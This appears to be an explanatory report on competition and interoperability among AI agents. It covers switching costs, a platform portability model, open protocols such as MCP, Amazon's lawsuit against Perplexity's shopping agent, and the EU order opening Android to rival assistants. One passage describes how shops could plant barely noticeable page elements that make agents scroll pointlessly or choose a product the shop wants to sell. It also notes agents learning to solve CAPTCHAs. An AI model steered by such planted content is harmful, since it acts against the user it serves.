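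In Katz and Shapiro's terms, this achieves compatibility through adapters instead of a shared standard, so the incumbent can no longer veto it. As evidence that agents can do such work, Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The best success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people, and agents have very likely improved since then. However, the benchmark does not measure migration, and Marro and Torr have no data on whether AI users switch more often when agents help them.

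Marro and Torr's argument covers only what a person can reach through an interface. An agent can copy a clinic's saved instructions and list of connected tools, but it can't copy a memory that the old supplier never displays or gain a right to export data that the contract doesn't grant. The old supplier may also forbid automated access in its terms of service. Marro and Torr also warn of security risks and of new lock-in around particular agent frameworks, which would leave the clinic able to replace its other products but not the agent that moves its data.

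The clinic also has to check that everything works after the move. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating work is falling fast, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and falls much more slowly. Suppose the clinic's switching cost of 15 consists of 10 for rebuilding workflows and 5 for testing them. If an agent cuts the rebuilding cost to 1, the clinic still pays 6. Marro and Torr are probably right that switching costs will fall, but even after a quick migration, the clinic will need to test a new assistant before letting it book patients unsupervised.

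### Why a platform might let developers leave

Lock-in also affects companies that build agents for other firms' platforms. Xie models what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a developer invests in an agent and the platform then changes the terms. A developer might spend a year on a refund agent, connecting it to payment systems and building up a record of successful tasks. Much of this work is useful only on that platform. The platform can then raise its fees or send customers to its own agent, and a developer who expects this will invest less.

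The platform loses as well, because agents depend on one another. If a refund needs an order agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a payment agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds 72% of the time, assuming independent failures. Raising the payment agent's success rate to 90% raises the whole job's to 81%, and the order agent's developer benefits without doing anything.

A promise never to raise fees would protect developers, but it would also bind the platform when computing costs rise or an agent turns out to be unsafe. Xie considers another remedy, an exit right that lets developers take part of what they have built to another platform. The model has five stages:

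1. The original platform commits to how much developers may export and how reliably it will verify their records.
2. A second platform announces how much of an imported record it will recognise.
3. Developers decide how much to invest.
4. The original platform sets its fees and decides which agents get customers.
5. Developers stay, leave or use both platforms.

At the fourth stage, the platform takes as much as it can without driving developers away, so each developer keeps only what it could earn elsewhere. More portability raises that amount. Developers anticipate this at the third stage and invest more. The effect is weaker, but still present, if developers can bargain for a better share.

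The main equation gives the platform's gain from a little more portability:

*N*Δ*e*′ − *Nr*′*e* − *C*′ − *T*′ − (1 − *v*)*H*′

Here *N* is the number of developers, *e* is what each invests, *r* is the return per unit of investment that each can protect by leaving, and a prime marks the change from a small increase in portability. The first term, the benefit, multiplies the extra investment by Δ, the part of its value that developers do not keep. From this the platform subtracts the extra return it must leave to developers on everything they have built (*Nr*′*e*), the cost of exporting and converting records (*C*), the business it loses to rivals (*T*), and the harm from false or outdated records (*H*), which shrinks as verification *v* becomes more reliable. The platform should allow more portability as long as the total is positive.

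Xie works through a numerical case with six developers, a verification reliability of 0.75 and portability measured from 0 to 1. The platform's profit is highest when portability is 0.42. Each developer invests 0.41 units at that level, compared with 0.20 if the platform allows no portability. Near zero portability, the platform's marginal benefit from allowing more is about 12.5 and its marginal cost is only 2.4. At 0.42, both are about 5.5, and the cost consists of 4.9 in returns left to developers, 0.3 in lost business and 0.3 in harm from bad records. In this case, a platform that cares only about profit would therefore give up part of its hold over developers.

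The level that is best for society as a whole is higher, about 0.84 with these parameters. The platform counts developers' better returns and rivals' new business as losses, but for society they are mostly transfers from one company to another. In such cases a profit-seeking platform is too closed. It can also be too open if moving agents around duplicates infrastructure, splits the market into parts too small to be efficient, or creates security risks that fall on others.

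Better verification of an agent's record does not always make the record more portable. A second platform has good reason to distrust a claim that an agent completed 10,000 refunds, since the agent may have run on a different model or handled easier cases. Xie proposes records that state the task, version, testing method, permissions and date. Better evidence makes the second platform more willing to accept the record, but it also makes leaving more attractive, so the original platform has to leave developers more money. If this loss outweighs the reduction in harm, the original platform will respond to better verification by allowing less portability. Both platforms may also do nothing, because neither benefits from preparing to export or accept records unless the other takes part. An agreement to recognise each other's records could solve this without requiring full portability.

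These results are theoretical, and Xie chose the model's parameters to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from a real platform. The model also leaves out price competition between similar platforms and the choices of ordinary users, so it can't show whether a clinic would find it easier to leave. Xie also had five small language models play developers. They invested no more when they had an exit right, although the correct answer was to invest 1.33 units more on average. Xie takes this as a sign that the models calculate badly, not as evidence about markets. A proper test would give some real developers a usable exit right and measure whether they invested more before any of them left.

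### The case for one owner

*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) starts from the argument, which many supporters of open systems skip, that even a monopoly platform has reason to admit outside products when that is efficient. If an independent scheduling tool makes a hospital's AI assistant worth 10 more to the hospital, the assistant's vendor can charge more for it, so excluding the tool would cost the vendor money. A vendor that keeps its system closed may therefore have a good reason.

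Farrell and Weiser take this argument seriously but describe eight exceptions in which a monopoly might close its platform inefficiently. Cennamo and Meyers (2026) describe such a case in *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets*. An outside company could use a platform to collect customers and then move them off it, so the platform's owner may block a useful product to protect itself. (Apple, Google, Qualcomm and the French telecoms regulator Arcep gave their project support or input.) Farrell and Weiser see no comparable reason for a monopoly to open its platform too far, whereas Xie does. They disagree about whether openness harms outsiders, and it is easy to imagine that it sometimes would with AI agents that can spend money and read private records.

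Integration can be efficient partly because a single owner can improve the whole product at once. The hospital suite's vendor might find that its assistant makes fewer mistakes when records search returns five lines instead of fifty, and change the search. An independent search company would be less free to do this because it has other customers who want all fifty lines. Cennamo and Meyers note that tight integration can give users a more consistent experience and help with innovations that need several parts to change together. A single vendor can also make such changes faster because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

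Integration can also remove a double mark-up, which arises when two companies with market power each add a profit margin to products that customers need together. Yoo (2021), in *Conway's Law, the Mirroring Hypothesis, and the Importance of Technological Considerations*, lists this among the efficiencies that led economists to view vertical integration more favorably, along with lower transaction costs. Suppose 120 hospitals might buy an assistant and a scheduling system together, and one drops out for every $1,000 on the combined price. Ignoring production costs, two separate monopolists would each charge $40,000, for a total of $80,000, and 40 hospitals would buy. A single owner would charge $60,000 for the pair, and 60 hospitals would buy. The hospitals pay less, and total revenue rises from $3.2 million to $3.6 million. Separate companies don't lower their prices to this level because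 each would bear the whole cost of its own price cut but share the extra customers with the other.

This argument depends on both companies having market power. If ten scheduling companies competed until their price was close to zero, the assistant's vendor would charge 60 thousand for the assistant alone, and the same 60 hospitals would buy. So an open interface that attracts competing suppliers can remove the second mark-up as well as a merger can.

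The last advantage of integration is that one party is accountable. In the refund that went wrong by 4,752 dollars, the shop and the billing company could each blame the other, but a shop that bought both agents from one supplier would know whom to call. This is very valuable to a small business without lawyers or engineers, though less so if the supplier's contract excludes liability. It also doesn't require common ownership, since a contractor could take responsibility for a system made of other companies' parts. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insurance and warranties for what AI agents do, and if they are right, this advantage will shrink.

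### Conditions that favour each

Cennamo and Meyers, drawing on earlier research, describe the relation between openness and innovation as an upside-down U. Outsiders won't invest in a platform that is too closed, but if a platform opens too far, or its openness is badly designed, users may stop trusting it and its owner may lose the incentive to maintain it. Where several platforms compete and customers can switch easily, the companies have good reason to find the right level of openness themselves. A hospital that can choose among five suites, and can take its data with it if it leaves, may be better off buying whichever works best, even if that suite is completely closed.

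The case for requiring openness is stronger when customers can't easily switch. Cennamo and Meyers would consider requiring it where a platform controls a lasting bottleneck, faces little competition and has no objective justification for refusing fair access. The platform's owner must also sell competing services or benefit from strong network effects. They would apply the requirement to specific functions, since opening the edges of a platform is less risky than opening its core. Ofcom considers the case strongest where using several services at once (multi-homing) is difficult or costly, and says it also depends on whether the services share core functions that use mature technology.

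The remedy also has to match the kind of lock-in. If the clinics stay with a supplier because other clinics use it, assistants from different suppliers need to be able to communicate. If they stay because their assistant holds five years of memory and settings, a message standard alone won't be enough, and they need an export that another supplier will accept.

It is hard to decide when regulators should require AI agents to be compatible. Cennamo and Meyers note that openness costs more when companies add it to a finished system than when they design for it from the start, which favors acting early, but Ofcom's warning about immature technology favors waiting. If a regulator had made MCP compulsory in 2025, the law would have required the sessions and handshakes that MCP's maintainers removed in July 2026. A right to export data and settings carries less of this risk because it leaves companies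 free to redesign how their systems communicate. It also addresses the switching costs that probably lock in most users of AI assistants today.

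## Do open protocols reduce the power of the largest AI companies?

Open protocols make it easier to compete with the largest AI companies in some of their businesses and make no difference in others. MCP and A2A, for example, let a small company connect its software to AI products it doesn't own, and their supporters hope this will weaken the largest companies. Those companies have different sources of power. Some own the computing hardware, some train the leading models, some hold years of data about their users, some run the assistants people open every day, and a few do all of this.

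Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* divides the supply of AI into layers, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top. According to the paper, a competitive market would have several rivals in each layer, and no company would operate in more than one. Google, by contrast, makes chips, rents out computing, trains models and puts them into its own products.

### Chips and cloud computing

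As of 2024, Nvidia supplied most of the processing power for AI, according to Stucke and Ezrachi. A competitor needs a chip design, a factory to make the chips and software that makes them usable, and an agent protocol provides none of these. Google now sells systems built around its own processors to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to growth in Google's cloud revenue. This gives buyers another supplier, but Google was already among the largest companies.

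Cloud computing is also concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% together. A year earlier they had 63%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Despite their smaller share, their combined quarterly revenue rose by about half, to roughly $102 billion, because the market grew by 55%.

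Newcomers have entered the cloud market, and some are AI companies. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists SpaceX/xAI, with 3% of the market, and Anthropic, with 2%, as new members of the top ten. Both got there by investing heavily in infrastructure. An MCP server has to run on computers, and the protocol doesn't make those computers cheaper to build. If MCP leads people to use agents more, the cloud companies will sell more computing.

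### Models

It is easier for new organisations to enter the market for models, at least for some kinds of model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers a single interface to hundreds of models. The number of organisations with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers publish their models for others to download and run, while the number of organisations that keep their models closed has stayed at ten since April 2025.

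The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes one obstacle for a new model, since an application can give it the same tools as the old one. But the new model's developer still has to pay for training, and that cost keeps most companies from joining the largest AI companies.

In a 2024 *Nature* article, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed", David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that the openness of published models would not by itself disperse power in AI, since a few companies control the resources needed to build and deploy large systems. Since then, running published models has become a competitive business. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies offering to run models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and found that at least ten companies offered each of 14 published models. Building the most capable models has not opened up to competition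 in the same way.

Customers have not moved to published models as much as the prices would suggest. These models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they had only about a quarter of usage on OpenRouter in December 2025, down from a peak of 45% in August. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. On those figures, closed models earn about six times as much per unit of use as published ones.

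Brookings says lock-in keeps customers on closed models, and that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed its GPT-3.5 interface. Demirer and colleagues suggest other explanations: benchmarks may miss something customers value, or customers may distrust published models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or poorer support. A shared interface should help customers leave if they stay because moving is expensive, but it will change little if they simply prefer the closed models.

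### Data and the case for protocols

O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power*, an essay from the AI Disclosures Project, argues that open protocols can disperse power. Its premise is that models are becoming interchangeable, so companies now compete over context, meaning the conversations, files and preferences that make an assistant useful to a particular person. More use produces more context, which improves the assistant and attracts more use. If one company holds the context, its customers find it hard to leave.

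MCP could interrupt this cycle, because a developer who keeps project files in one service and code in another could connect a new assistant to both. According to the essay, competition will then shift from model makers to whoever builds the best application. That would weaken a company whose main advantage is its model, but not one that also owns the leading application.

The same essay acknowledges limits to this argument. Google became the dominant provider of both browsers and email, although the open protocols behind the web and email let anyone enter. A protocol also carries only the data that the company holding it chooses to expose. When the essay appeared, Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own chatbot but did not offer other developers the full profile. OpenAI did not let developers read a user's ChatGPT memory, even with the user's consent. Companies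 can also close an interface they once opened.

For these reasons the essay proposes three measures beyond protocols. The largest platforms and model providers would have to release user-owned context to accredited developers, free of charge and with the user's consent. An assistant's memory would become a separate service that several applications can use, and there would be restrictions on what companies may do with intimate conversations. The first proposal follows the EU's payments law, which requires banks to give licensed companies free access to core account data. But bank records are fairly standardized, while nobody has yet defined the "core" of the information an assistant holds about someone.

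Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry more about the protocols themselves. If agents built for different protocols can't work together, they argue, developers will drift towards a few central platforms that dictate how everyone builds. They also reject the idea of waiting for the market to choose a winner, because a winner such as A2A need not stay neutral. They propose a small set of common rules based on existing web technology:

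- Agents exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use.
- Each agent publishes a document, in plain language if its owner likes, that explains how to work with it.
- Agents keep track of conversations with ordinary web sessions and store longer memories in ordinary databases.
- Search engines for agents find them by visiting their web addresses, as they do with websites.

To test this, the team modified the software of three agent protocols, with about 200 lines of code for each, so that agents using different protocols could find and talk to one another. The changes added one to three milliseconds to a request, while the language model took an average of 3.3 seconds to answer.

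The experiment shows that the technical barrier is low, but it can't show that dominant companies would adopt the rules, or that customers would move if they did. The proposal for discovery could also make a new company powerful. If most agents find each other through one search engine, its owner will decide which agents get work, even if the messages follow an open standard.

### The company that runs the assistant

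*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) examines the advice to "go headless" that investors and founders now give to companies with specialised AI products. A company that goes headless gives up its own screens and workflow and offers its expertise as a tool for general-purpose agents to call. Customers used to buy specialised products as complete packages because assembling the pieces themselves was too much trouble. An agent can now do much of the assembly, so customers are less willing to pay for it.

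A hypothetical firm of eight people makes software that works out the customs code for imported goods. It publishes an MCP server, and a large assistant starts sending it questions from importers. Soon the assistant sends a million questions a year at $1 each, and the firm has closed its website because hardly anyone visits it. MCP has been very good for a firm this small, because it brought customers the firm could never have afforded to find.

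The assistant's owner could then build its own customs tool. If the new tool handles the easy 80% of questions and forwards the rest, the firm's income drops from $1 million to $200,000, leaving it with the questions that take the most work. Economists call it platform envelopment when one platform absorbs another's functions and uses its existing customers to promote the combined product.

The assistant's owner could divert questions from the firm without building anything, either by changing which customs tool the assistant tries first or by favouring tools that support a new extension to the protocol. The firm might find out only when it stops receiving questions.

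The owner could also learn from the firm's answers. If the terms of service allow it, the owner could train its models on a million questions with expert answers, which are good training data. Hydari and Muzaffar note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' data from training by default, so this risk is greater with consumer accounts and small businesses that use AI tools informally. Even without training on the answers, the owner can see which tools people use most and which answers they correct, and use this to decide what to build next.

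MCP permits all of this because its specification governs only how an assistant calls a tool once it has decided to do so. A contract could give the firm notice of changes and limit how its data is used, but most companies that connect through an open protocol don't have one. Hydari and Muzaffar mention the plugin that Wolfram, a maker of mathematics software, built for ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI later discontinued all plugins.

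Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often an assistant's owner pushes out the tools connected to it. An owner that replaces a good tool with a bad one makes its assistant worse, but this restrains the owner only if users notice the difference and can leave. An importer, for example, might not notice a wrong customs code until an inspector does.

The small firm has two good defences. The first is to work with several assistants, which a shared protocol makes much cheaper. If three assistants each supply a third of its income and one takes over the easy questions, the firm loses about 27% of its income, instead of the 80% it would lose if it relied on that assistant alone.

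The second is to keep the work that someone must answer for. The firm could employ a licensed customs broker who signs the declaration, and keep records that explain each decision to an inspector. Hydari and Muzaffar expect profits to go to the owners of such assets, which are hard to copy and are needed to make the AI's output usable. They compare this to the history of the CT scanner. EMI invented it, but GE and Siemens earned more from it because they had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks.

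They don't recommend this to everyone. A company that extracts data from documents may do well as a tool inside other people's agents if customers can easily check its output. The defence also doesn't last forever, since regulators and customers may eventually accept automated checks in place of a signature. But if a firm gives up its records and direct contact with customers along with its website, it may not realise what it has lost until the assistant's owner no longer needs the firm.

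### How readily customers change models

An assistant's owner has less power over tool makers if users can easily switch to another assistant. The best data on how often people switch come from developers who pay to call models from their own software, and these developers try new models quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. A shorter 2026 version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also reports frequent turnover among the leading companies.

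Some of this turnover was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as fast as usage of the new model rose, and rival models were hardly affected. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, quickly became popular without any obvious loss to other models, so it seems to have attracted mostly new usage. Market shares can therefore change a lot without many customers switching suppliers.

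*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that customers may stay even when leaving looks easy. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Yet Claude was more popular than Gemini in both coding applications examined. Developers may have liked something that the benchmark didn't measure, or the applications may have worked better with Claude. The Gemini model was also very new, and its first version had usage limits.

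Fradkin also found that four popular applications each used a mix of models. Each application as a whole was therefore multi-homing, but its individual users might each have stuck to one model.

Demirer and colleagues examined individual firms' usage in data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about half by mid-2025. But in June 2025, most firms that used several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their usage. The researchers conclude that firms were mostly experimenting.

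Even this probably overstates how many firms used several suppliers through Azure, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there at the time. A firm that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same month would count as multi-homing while depending entirely on OpenAI. The data could also miss firms that did use several suppliers, such as one that used OpenAI's models through Azure and Anthropic's through Amazon.

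OpenRouter's customers are unusual too. Many are start-ups, and nearly half of recent usage is for programming. They have also chosen to pay a fee of about 5% for a service designed to make changing models easy. They call models through OpenRouter's own interface, whereas MCP connects applications to tools. So the turnover on OpenRouter is good evidence that a common interface can support competition between models, but not that agent protocols have done so.

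None of these data cover people who use ChatGPT or a similar assistant directly. Developers usually keep their own records when they change models, but if an office has used one assistant for two years, the assistant's memory and saved instructions may be on the supplier's servers. Developers' behaviour on OpenRouter is therefore not evidence that such an office can leave just as easily.

This gap matters for the customs firm because its questions come from an assistant that people use directly. The application developers who switch models most easily are generally not the people whose choices would restrain that assistant's owner.

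### Where protocols can make a difference

Open protocols are most likely to reduce concentration among the companies that make tools. The customs firm can offer its software to every assistant that supports MCP, but a rival can quickly do the same, so no tool maker can rely for long on being the only one with a connection. Protocols can also help new model makers, as long as users reach the models through an independent application that can switch between them.

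Open protocols can't do much about market power in chips or cloud computing, where entry depends on capital and manufacturing. Their effect on data depends on whether its owners share it, by choice or because the law requires it.

Open protocols could either reduce or increase concentration among AI assistants. They let a new assistant offer thousands of tools on its first day, which would once have taken years of negotiation. But the largest assistant can offer the same tools, and O'Reilly notes that MCP may already be increasing the use of established companies' chatbots by giving them more tools. If people can move an assistant's memory of them to a competitor, and several assistants remain popular, tool makers will have some bargaining power. If most people stay with one assistant, an open protocol will give its owner access to other companies' tools without requiring it to treat those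 companies fairly.

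## What happens when a platform refuses to connect with rival AI?

A platform that refuses to connect with a rival's AI may end up connected to it anyway. The rival's agent can use the platform's website as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking. A regulator can also order the platform to give rivals access. In the United States, an appeals court has so far let an AI company's agent shop on Amazon against Amazon's wishes. In the European Union, regulators have ordered Google to open parts of Android, its phone software, and Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp. Agents that imitate people get access sooner, but only to what their users can reach. A legal order can open much more of a platform, but it can take years, and the platform may keep some control over who gets access.

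### Agents that click through the website

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to reorder coffee filters from an online shop that offers no interface for agents. The shop still has to show its pages to people, so the assistant can open the website in her browser, where she is already logged in, find the filters among her past orders and press "buy". Marro and Torr expect agents to serve as universal adapters in this way, and argue that companies therefore gain little by closing their interfaces.

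Older programs for automating websites followed fixed scripts and broke when a page's layout changed. Agents can adapt to the new layout, and they are getting better at solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Marro and Torr admit clicking through pages is less efficient than a direct connection, but they think it works well enough for hundreds of sites. By early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Amazon had all released agents or browsers that use websites this way.

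Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, expect the largest platforms to resist AI assistants made by other companies. Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024, and advertisers pay because people look at the pages. An assistant asked to buy coffee filters goes straight to the product and ignores the sponsored listings. People also start their search with the assistant instead of the platform, so shops may pay the assistant's owner, rather than the platform, to recommend their products.

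A platform could build its own agent, but an agent that only shops on Amazon can't book a flight, so people with more complicated errands will still want a general one. It could also restrict its software interface or charge for it, as Google, X and Reddit have done, but this doesn't affect agents that use the ordinary web pages. Lin and colleagues therefore think some platforms will find it rational to sabotage agents, though they don't endorse doing so. A shop could add page elements that people hardly notice but that make an agent scroll pointlessly or choose the product the shop wants to sell. In research they cite, pop-up windows significantly reduced agents' success rates.

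This forecast probably applies better to a search engine than to a shop. A shop that confuses an agent may lose a sale, but a search engine funded by advertising earns little from the agent's visit anyway. The platform would also have to guess which model an agent uses and what the user asked for.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon asked a court to keep an AI agent made by a rival, the AI search company Perplexity, out of its store. The agent, called the Assistant, is built into Perplexity's Comet browser and can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Amazon could have recognised and blocked the Assistant if it had a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text a browser uses to identify itself,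 but Perplexity declined to give it one.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the lawsuit continues. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

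The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the ban during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. It held that Amazon would probably lose on this claim because Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity itself, accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that logged in from its maker's own servers, without using the customer's browser.

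In its lawsuit, Amazon described the Assistant as a security risk and accused Perplexity of ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Perplexity has an obvious interest in this explanation, but Lin and colleagues predicted the same motive. Amazon may be concerned about both security and advertising.

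Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, so Comet's users can keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The victory is narrow because the judges confined their ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for agents or for liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. Amazon might still win with a different legal claim or better evidence. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to keep its pages usable by agents, so Amazon could add a check that the Assistant can't pass, and the customer would then have to order the coffee filters herself.

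The dispute over identification is harder to settle than the one over access. If the Assistant identified itself, Amazon could ask the customer to confirm unusually large orders and could more easily investigate when an agent bought a hundred boxes instead of one. But Amazon could also use that information to exclude a competitor. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would protect customers' choice only if the platform couldn't refuse an agent merely because a rival made it.

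### Google's control over Android phones

On a phone, the operating system controls whether one app can see or operate another. Android's Computer Control feature allows this, but Google reserves it for its own services, such as its assistant Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A rival assistant can't use it to click through a shop's app. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices, so agents that imitate human users still depend on Google's permission for much of what people do on their phones.

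The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets regulators require that permission. It places special duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission has designated under the Act. Among other things, Article 6(7) requires them to give developers free and effective access to the hardware and software features that an operating system controls. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this duty means for AI on Android, and it issued its decision on 16 July.

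The decision is legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This type of procedure can't lead to fines, because it clarifies a duty without judging whether Google has broken it. However, if Google later breaks the DMA, the fine can reach 10% of its yearly revenue worldwide, or 20% if it does so repeatedly, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

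### What a rival assistant will be able to do

The decision covers 11 features in four groups. They let a user start the assistant, let the assistant understand what the user is doing, let it act in other apps, and give it the computing resources it needs.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open when the user presses the button | No |
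| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data on the phone | Search data from several apps at once | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | Yes |
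| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app in the background | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

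The woman who needs coffee filters could wake a small company's assistant by voice from across the kitchen. The assistant could open the shop's app in a separate virtual window, place the order and add the delivery to Google Calendar while she reads her messages. Google has to make Calendar available for such tasks, along with Gmail, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone.

Access must be free and must also work on other manufacturers' Android phones. It must be as effective as the access Google's own services get, without needless steps for the user, and Google can't reserve it for the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own assistant. Phone makers can still choose default apps and don't have to add hardware.

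An assistant can search an app's stored data or call one of its built-in functions only if both the app's developer and the user have agreed. For screen automation, the Commission's explanation mentions only the user's consent. A shop that doesn't want agents in its app could therefore end up in a dispute like Amazon's, this time over Google's software operating its app.

The Commission leaves the technical design to Google, which avoids fixing an immature interface in law but will make compliance harder for outsiders to check. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, points out that the April draft often required specific programming interfaces, which rivals could call and test on their own. The final text more often requires equivalent functions, which Google could provide in less visible ways.

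### Google as the examiner of its rivals

An assistant that can read data from every app and act on it can do a lot of damage if it is badly made or an attacker takes it over. The Commission therefore lets Google set conditions on privacy, security and integrity for the five features marked in the table. The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial requirements. Live access to the microphone and camera is not among the five, perhaps because Android apps already need the user's permission for both.

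Google must publish draft terms for the certification programme by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Each applicant must get an answer within four weeks. Google must then make the features available in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Anyone who applies on the first day should have an answer two months before that deadline. Google has until Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

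Independent third parties will help certify assistants, but *Keeping the Gate* finds that Google keeps much of the control. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause severe and immediate harm, though the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. Some of the conditions are hard to measure, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The five restricted features are among the most valuable to a competitor, since they let an assistant learn what the user is doing and then act.

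The Commission took a stricter view in an earlier decision about Apple's iPhone software, holding that a gatekeeper can't decide at its own discretion which companies benefit from interoperability, and that distrust of a third party is too subjective to justify excluding it. The commentary suggests that the Commission now considers AI agents riskier than the physical devices in the Apple case. This seems reasonable, because an agent can read someone's email and reply to it, unlike a pair of headphones. But the greater risk only justifies requiring agents to pass an examination, and Google is a poor choice to oversee one for its own competitors.

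The public will also see less of Google's reporting. The draft required Google to provide public versions of its initial, monthly and other progress reports. Google now has to do this routinely only for the final report on each feature. The other reports become public only if the Commission asks for a version without confidential information. A company that suspects unfair treatment will therefore have less evidence for a complaint.

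### Google's objections and appeal

Google says that Android is already open and interoperable and that the decision would weaken "vital security protections", according to Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). The Commission answers that users must consent to each kind of access, that Google may screen assistants for access to the sensitive features, and that EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Consent can fail when people tap "allow" without reading, so much of the protection will depend on Google's screening.

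Google's privacy objection is stronger against a companion decision about search. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, at a price set by a formula. The Commission says it developed the anonymisation method with privacy experts, and Google may check beforehand whether a recipient poses serious security or data-protection risks. Google maintains that people's private searches could still leak. It couldn't recall data that a competitor had already copied, whereas it could switch off an Android feature that turned out to be dangerous.

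On 29 September 2026 Google announced that it had appealed against both decisions to the EU's General Court. It also asked for a temporary suspension, which Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) says covers only the duty to share search data. As of 2 November the court had published no timetable for ruling on that request. In its only ruling so far on suspending a DMA decision, the court turned down TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which had shown only abstract harm. Google may have a better case because it can point to a specific kind of data. Unless the court intervenes, Google has to keep preparing Android for August 2027 while the appeal continues.

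### Apple's decision not to launch

Apple introduced its new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones and iPads with that year's software. The missing features include the new Siri, updated writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera app. According to 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, EU users would still get Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, which don't fall under the same gatekeeper duties.

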